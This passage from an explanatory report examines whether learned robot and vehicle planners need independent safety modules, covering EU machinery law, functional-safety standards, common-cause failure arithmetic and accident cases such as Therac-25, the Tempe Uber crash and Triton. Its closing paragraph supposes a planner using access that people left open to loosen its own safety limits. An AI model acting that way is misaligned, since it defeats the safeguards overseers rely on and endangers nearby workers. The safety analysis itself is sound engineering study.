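That rule separates the machine from its remote supervisor, not one part of the machine from another. If a vehicle's onboard planner also performed the safety functions, the vehicle would still be performing them by itself. It is unclear how the rule applies to NVIDIA's forklift application, in which software connected to cameras in the building mutes the forklift's own safety function. The answer may depend on whether the cameras count as part of the machine.

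An autonomous mobile machine must work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Here too, the text does not require those devices to be separate from the sensors the planner uses.

Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after it is sold takes on the manufacturer's duties. A digital change can count, but only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it increases the risk, and it calls for new protective devices or extra measures for stability or strength. A planned update therefore doesn't count. A technician's change from 2.0 to 1.0 m may not count either, because the remedy is to restore the old number, not to add a new guard. The technician's employer would still have duties under workplace safety law.

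### What counts as self-evolving?

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) requires an independent body to assess six categories. Two of them concern safety functions that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine.

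The law does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a module that keeps learning in the warehouse. The dispute is whether it also covers a neural network that learned to recognise people before sale and has not changed since. Most learned safety software is of this second kind.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that such frozen networks are included because the risk comes from behaviour that emerged through learning, whether or not the learning continues. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading, but the law gives that reading some support. One ground for putting a serious risk on the compulsory list is uncertainty in the methods for assessing new technologies, which also applies to frozen networks.

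Other parts of the text support a narrow reading. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise during the machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. A frozen network does not evolve during that time, so this requirement would have nothing to apply to.

The European Commission's guide to the law may settle the matter in practice, although it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which follows the drafting, reports that an expert group endorsed the first chapters on 5 November 2026. Those chapters cover protection against corruption and two points of section 1.2.1, but not point (d), which contains the ban on harmful changes. The editorial group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

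For now, a learned detector would probably need an outside assessment under either reading. A device that detects people is on a second list, for which the manufacturer can do its own assessment if it follows harmonised standards, which are official European standards that cover the legal requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no such standards for AI are available yet under this law.

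The compulsory list also gives manufacturers a reason to separate the planner from the module, though the law does not require it. The built-in category applies only to systems that ensure safety functions. If a conventional scanner and controller protect people, the learned planner can stay outside the assessment, and its developers can retrain it without involving the independent body each time. If the planner's own network detects people for safety, each retraining may again raise the question of whether it needs assessment.

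### The start date and the AI rules

The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027. Some older summaries, including the European Parliament's, give 14 January, which was the date before an official correction. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, manufacturers have no transitional phase in which they can choose between the old directive and the new regulation. Machines placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can still be sold.

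Four European industry associations, including those for machine tools and materials handling, asked to delay parts of the Machinery Regulation, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. They wanted the cybersecurity provisions to start on 11 December 2027, and the rules on self-evolving systems to start at least 24 months after the official guidance was complete. They argued that nobody had yet clarified what "self-evolving" meant. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that machines using AI for safety are high-risk for good reason. In an updated paper in 2026, the associations dropped the request on self-evolving systems without explanation but kept the one on cybersecurity, citing costs of more than €1 million for each platform architecture.

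The European Union did adopt a separate change, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Under it, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change that regulation's January 2027 start date.

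Writing for the trade union confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that this leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards in the meantime. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why.

Their concern about content is reasonable, because nobody knows how fully the Commission will carry over duties on matters such as training data and bias. The concern about timing is weaker. The same Omnibus postponed the AI Act's own requirements for safety components in products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then anyway. The ban on harmful changes applies from January 2027. So does a duty to make it possible to record the safety decisions of self-evolving systems and to keep those records for a year. Whether the imagined forklift would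 need such a record depends on what "self-evolving" covers.

### What the functional-safety standards ask for

The standards come closer than the law to requiring separation. Under IEC 61508, a designer can leave the ordinary control system out of the safety case only if it is separate from and independent of the safety system. Even then, the designer may not assume that the control system will fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The MiR250's personnel detection is rated about 14 times better than that limit. If the control system does not meet these conditions, the designer has to treat it as part of the safety system, which would be extremely difficult for a large learned planner.

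IEC 61508 allows safety and ordinary functions to share hardware if the designer can show that a failure of the ordinary functions cannot cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. When they run on one computer, the designer must protect the safety program's memory and its share of processor time, much as a hypervisor does. Without such proof, everything on the computer counts as safety-related.

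ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related machine controls, is more specific about programs that share a controller and requires that ordinary signals cannot weaken safety signals. If the vehicle may drive when either the scanner or the planner reports the field clear, a false report from the planner can cancel a stop. Requiring both to report it clear means the planner can only add stops. The standard also requires a dedicated tool for changing stored settings, protection against unauthorised access and a check that the controller received the intended values.

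For safety circuits with two channels, ISO 13849-1 uses a points system to guard against common cause failure. A design needs 65 out of 100 points. Physically separating the signal paths earns 15, using different technologies earns 20, and protecting against electrical interference and contamination earns 25, so a design can pass without physical separation. The points apply to channels within the safety system, not to the separation between the module and the planner.

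ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, builds on these general rules. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements and incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work alongside people. It applies to arms such as the RO1, while ISO 3691-4 covers driverless warehouse vehicles.

Standards work on AI is less advanced. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using a conventional safety function to protect people from equipment that AI controls. A learned planner with a separate scanner is an example of the second, and existing standards already cover it fairly well. A module that recognises people with a neural network is an example of the first, and failure rates for its electronics are not enough to show that it is safe. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements, so ISO and IEC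 have been developing a further specification, TS 22440, to provide them.

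## How much protection has separation given in practice?

A separate module prevents an accident only if it works at the moment the planner fails. Safety ratings mostly measure how often the module fails by itself, but accidents depend much more on how often it fails at the same time as the planner.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose the planner on the example vehicle makes one dangerous error in every 1,000 hours of driving, and the module misses one in 1,000 of these errors. If the two fail independently, an accident happens once in every million hours (1,000 × 1,000).

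Now suppose that 5% of the planner's errors arise in conditions that also blind the module, such as thick dust in an aisle. The module cannot help in those cases, and it still misses one in 1,000 of the rest. If *p* is the planner's error rate, *c* the share of errors that also blind the module, and *m* the share of the remaining errors that the module misses, then:

accidents per hour = *p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*)

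With *p* = 0.001, *c* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.001, this gives about 0.000051 accidents per hour, or one every 19,600 hours. That is 51 times the rate under independence.

| Share of planner errors that also blind the module | Hours between accidents | Accident rate compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 2 times |
| 1% | 91,000 | 11 times |
| 5% | 19,600 | 51 times |
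| 20% | 5,000 | 201 times |

The module is still well worth having. If *c* is 5%, it would reduce accidents in a fleet of 100 vehicles that each run 5,000 hours a year from about 500 a year to about 25. But an engineer who assumed independence would have predicted one accident every two years.

Dust that blinds both systems is a common-cause failure. When such failures cause most accidents, improving the module's parts prevents few of them. Halving the 5% of errors that affect both systems would almost halve the fleet's accidents, while reducing the module's misses among other errors from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would cut accidents by less than 2%.

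### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs that do the same job, and a vote decides between the programs' answers. Engineers once hoped that writing the programs separately would almost automatically make them fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this statistically.

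Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

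Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. That is ten times the roughly 126 joint failures expected from independent programs, based on the published statistics. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Pairs of programs varied widely around the average. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed all of those tests too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same test. As a backup, the Irvine program would have prevented none of the Virginia program's failures. A different Irvine program never failed on the same test as the Virginia one, so it would have been an ideal backup.

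Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson initially analysed involved programs from both universities, so distance between the teams had not prevented them.

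The experiment was limited to programs of at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced programmer's program also shared several faults with others. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs that failed the same test may have given different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other applications and did not show N-version programming to be useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

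The other obstacle to the method was cost, which has largely disappeared. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of one program, because language models have made each version cheap. It is at least as doubtful that these versions fail independently as it was for versions written by students. Versions from one language model in effect share an author, and different models may have learned from much of the same code.

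### Why separate systems find the same situations hard

Two unconnected systems can still fail together because some situations are difficult for both. If one system fails, the situation is more likely to be a difficult one, so the other system is more likely to fail too. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) summarises the theory behind this.

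Suppose that 1% of the people a vehicle meets are hard to detect, perhaps because they wear dark clothes in a dim aisle. The planner and the module each miss 10% of these people and 0.01% of everyone else, and within each group their misses are independent. Both systems then miss the same person about 100 times in a million encounters, almost always someone who is hard to detect. Each system misses about 0.11% of people overall, and multiplying those two rates would wrongly give about 1.2 shared misses in a million.

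That is 83 times the expected number, although the two systems share no processor, wire or line of code. Physical separation cannot reduce it. The theory expresses the difference as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(*θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ)

Here *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ are the chances that systems A and B fail in a given situation. Their covariance across situations is positive if the same situations are hard for both.

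The correlation between the two systems' misses can also be negative. Suppose the planner uses a camera that misses 10% of people in the dark, and the module uses a lidar that misses 10% of people in dust. Darkness and dust each affect 1% of encounters and never occur together, and each system misses 0.01% of people otherwise. Each system then misses 0.11% of people overall, but both miss the same person in only about 0.2 of every million encounters, a sixth of the rate expected if their misses were independent. Choosing sensors with different weaknesses can therefore improve safety more than choosing sensors with fewer weaknesses.

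### Do cameras and lidars fail together?

Comparable measurements for cameras, lidars and learned detectors are hard to find, partly because joint failures are rare even when they are far too common for safety. To be 95% confident that the module misses no more than 5% of the planner's errors, engineers would have to see it catch about 59 in a row. At one error per 1,000 hours, the fleet of 100 vehicles would need about six weeks. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 errors and six years, during which the developers would have retrained the planner.

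Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical software needs, experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent, and subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. Testing one detector alone cannot justify that assumption either. For example, the test of Perception Simplex on Waymo recordings looked for obstacles that the geometric method missed, not for obstacles that both it and a planner's network missed.

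Records from individual accidents sometimes show what each sensor detected. In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US investigation report, the radar detected her 5.6 s before the impact and the lidar 5.2 s before. She becomes visible on the forward camera's recording only about 2 s before the impact.

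Darkness evidently hampered the camera far more than the other two sensors, so the three did not fail together. The car still hit her because all three sensors fed the same software. Each time that software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly treated her as standing still or travelling along the next lane.

Diverse sensors are little help if a single program interprets them all. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of the 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia. The cause was a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from sensor data, and that algorithm had no diverse backup.

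### A simple channel that may be perfect

Multiplying two failure rates is justified in one special case. Littlewood and Rushby consider two channels, either of which can bring a system to a safe state. One is complex and will occasionally fail. The other is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it has no design fault that could make it fail dangerously.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was all faultless. Its secondary system is hardwired and does much less. Either one can shut down the reactor.

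The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the system cannot fail.
2. If it is not perfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex channel does.
3. A fault somewhere in the simple channel gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this particular occasion.

The third step makes the multiplication valid. The chance of a system failure is at most the chance that the complex channel fails on a given occasion, multiplied by the chance that the simple channel is imperfect. Difficult situations no longer invalidate the calculation, because whether the simple channel is imperfect does not depend on the situation.

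Some causes can still defeat both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby give these their own probability *C* and assume that both channels then fail for certain:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*ₐ × *P*ᵦ

In one example, the complex channel fails on 1 in 1,000 occasions (*P*ₐ = 10⁻³), and assessors put the chance that the simple channel is imperfect at 1 in 100 (*P*ᵦ = 10⁻²). With *C* = 10⁻⁵, the system fails on at most about 2 in 100,000 occasions, which is 50 times better than the complex channel alone. Half of the remaining risk comes from *C*. If engineers made both channels ten times better and *C* stayed the same, the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. British nuclear assessors recommend never claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, however good the evidence looks.

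These probabilities are partly judgements, so assessors may get them wrong. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, a follow-up by Littlewood and Povyakalo, deals with that uncertainty. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one of its results as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. Someone who is 95% sure of one claim and 90% sure of the other has doubts of 5% and 10%, and so can be 85% sure of the product of the two claims.

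For a robot, the result depends on what the simple channel includes. A program that compares a measured distance with a stored 2.0 m has a fair chance of being perfect, but a neural network that recognises people has no chance, because everyone expects it to miss somebody eventually. *P*ᵦ is then 1, and the formula cannot be used to claim any benefit from the module, even though the module may still prevent most accidents.

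A laser scanner falls between the two. It can miss dark fabric, so it does not detect people perfectly. Engineers could instead claim that it never misses an object of a certain size that reflects enough light, much as Perception Simplex guarantees detection only above a certain height. They would then have to include dark clothing in *C*, and it might well be the largest item there.

A second channel also adds false stops. Littlewood and Rushby count these separately because they happen during normal operation and do not become rarer when real emergencies are rare. Attempts to avoid false alarms have weakened separate protection more than once.

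### An alarm that another computer could suppress

In February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines stopped over Europe. The tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was supposed to be in charge. Both had known faults. The one the system judged healthier produced correct commands but could not send them to the pumps.

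The aircraft also had an independent fuel monitor, which could warn the crew when a tank was low. But the warning computer ignored this monitor unless both fuel computers had failed, and by its own criteria they had not. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to avoid false warnings, since the fuel computers had better data. The investigators recommended that the monitor always be able to trigger the warning.

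The monitor had its own measurements and its output was correct, but it protected nobody because that output passed through a rule that relied on the monitored system. A robot has the same weakness if its override works only when the planner also reports a fault.

### Therac-25: the same bug with and without interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

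An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe settings and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25, which relied much more on software. That software reused routines from the Therac-20, so the two machines shared some software errors.

One software error caused two overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. After the operator chose X-rays or electrons, the software spent about 8 seconds setting magnets. If she corrected her choice during that time, one part of the software registered the change and another did not. The machine could then switch on the beam with some components set for X-rays and others for electrons.

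A physicist at the University of Chicago checked a Therac-20 for the bug that had killed a patient in Tyler and found that the machine had always had it. Whenever a new class of students practised on it, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The students triggered the bug by correcting their entries in unusual ways, but the protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance.

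This is about as close to a controlled experiment as accidents offer, and it strongly favours separate hardware. But it concerns only one bug; other overdoses had other causes, and the Therac-20's interlocks might not have prevented all of them. The record is also incomplete, because nobody officially investigated the accidents (Leveson, *Medical Devices*).

AECL's 1983 safety analysis gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. The analysis did not justify either figure, and it left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them.

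After the accidents, AECL added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. According to Leveson and Turner, this protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, not just the known ones. The machine had lacked redundancy, and a clinic in Vancouver had already fitted its own extra interlock, which AECL called redundant.

Not all later designers drew the same conclusion. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A robot's stop circuit is a hardware backup only if it still works when every program on board is wrong.

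### Tempe: protection that was switched off

The car in the Tempe crash was a Volvo XC90 with Volvo's own collision-avoidance system, which could detect pedestrians and brake for them. The system worked when a person drove the car, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's automated system took over.

The NTSB gives two reasons why Volvo's automatic braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. The two companies' radars operated on the same frequencies and would probably have interfered with each other. The brakes also weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them. The car lost its independent layer of protection because of an integration problem, not because anyone had judged that layer unnecessary.

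Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. In 17 of them, braking slowed the car enough for her to get out of its way, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation probably overstates somewhat how well Volvo's system would have performed. It assumed ideal sensors and had the car detect the pedestrian at 50 m, about 2.5 s before impact, but the recording from Uber's camera shows her only from about 2 s before impact. The NTSB also gives 43 mph as the highest speed at which the system protected pedestrians, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when the system would have begun to brake. Even so, braking would have started 1.4 s before impact, so a somewhat later detection might still have been early enough.

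Uber's own software had an emergency response, but Uber had weakened it to avoid false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, to check the hazard or give the human operator time to react. If the limited braking allowed after that second could not prevent the collision, the software did not brake hard to make it less severe. In Tempe, it detected the emergency 1.2 s before impact and then waited for one second.

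A simple module that braked for any object in the lane, without identifying it, could have done better. The lidar placed the woman partly in the car's lane 1.5 s before the impact. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 28 m away and travelling at 19.6 m/s. The police estimated that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so it needed just over 21 m to stop. The module would have stopped the car in time if it had reacted within about 0.35 s. This is a rough calculation with little room for error.

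The last layer of protection was the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. A company's decisions can also be a common cause of failure. Uber's decisions weakened the software's braking, the car maker's system and the human supervision at the same time.

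Uber and Volvo solved the integration problem within nine months. They changed the frequency of Uber's radars and set a rule for which command the brakes would follow. When testing resumed in December 2018, Volvo's system stayed on.

### Triton: a separate controller on a shared network

Petrochemical plants use separate safety controllers that shut the process down if pressures or temperatures become dangerous. In 2017, attackers targeted the controllers at a plant in the Middle East with malware called Triton. The FBI dates the attacks to June and August, and the US government has attributed the malware to a Russian state research institute.

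The safety controller was a separate device with a physical key switch, which had a position that let engineers reprogram the controller. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, the key was in that position during the attack. The controller was also connected to the plant's operations network, contrary to recommended practice. Turning the key out of the programming position or keeping the controller off that network would have made the attack much harder.

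The attackers meant to disable the safety system. Their attack instead caused a fault, and the system shut the refinery down twice, according to the US Justice Department's account in The Record's *DOJ unseals indictments of four Russian govt officials for cyberattacks*. A safety system designed to shut the plant down when the system itself has a fault can protect people even after someone has broken into it. The outcome was partly luck, because attackers who avoided the fault might have left the refinery running without protection.

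The manufacturer afterwards advised isolating the safety network, removing the key and locking it away. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security added that operators' screens should show an alarm whenever the key is in the programming position. Such an alarm is sensible for robots too, because if a technician unlocks a vehicle's limits and forgets to lock them again, the vehicle drives exactly as before and shows no sign of the mistake.

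### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system that continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has not reacted by the last moment when recovery is possible, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it out of the dive. By the early 2020s, it had been credited with saving more than ten pilots.

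The planner here is a human pilot, and the most common causes of pilot failure, such as blood draining from the brain, do not affect a computer with a map. The value of *c* is therefore close to zero for those failures. The system could still fail if its position were wrong or an obstacle were missing from its map, and a pilot relying on the same navigation data would share the position error.

A robot's planner and its safety module are more alike than a pilot and a terrain map, because both are machines that sense the same aisle through the same dust. The success in fighters therefore shows what an override can achieve under favourable conditions, but it doesn't predict how well one would work in a warehouse.

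### What such cases can show

Neither a list of accidents nor a count of rescued pilots shows how often separation works. A list of accidents makes it look worse than it is, because investigators report on failures and not on routine successes, such as a scanner stopping a vehicle as intended. Even the staff in Chicago did not know for years that the blown fuses on their Therac-20 were preventing overdoses. A count of rescued pilots makes separation look better than it is, because it leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent.

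The cases are better evidence of how people lose protection they already have. Designers replaced interlocks with software on the Therac-25 and let one computer suppress another's warning on the A340. Uber and Volvo switched off a working system, and someone at the petrochemical plant left a key in the wrong position. These cases and the German estimate that people bypass more than a third of protective devices on machines suggest that a module's owners have so far been a greater threat to it than the device it supervises.

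No machine loosened its own limits in these cases, but none was capable of deciding to. The cases do show that access people left open by mistake can stay open unnoticed, and a planner able to use such access would not have to create it first.
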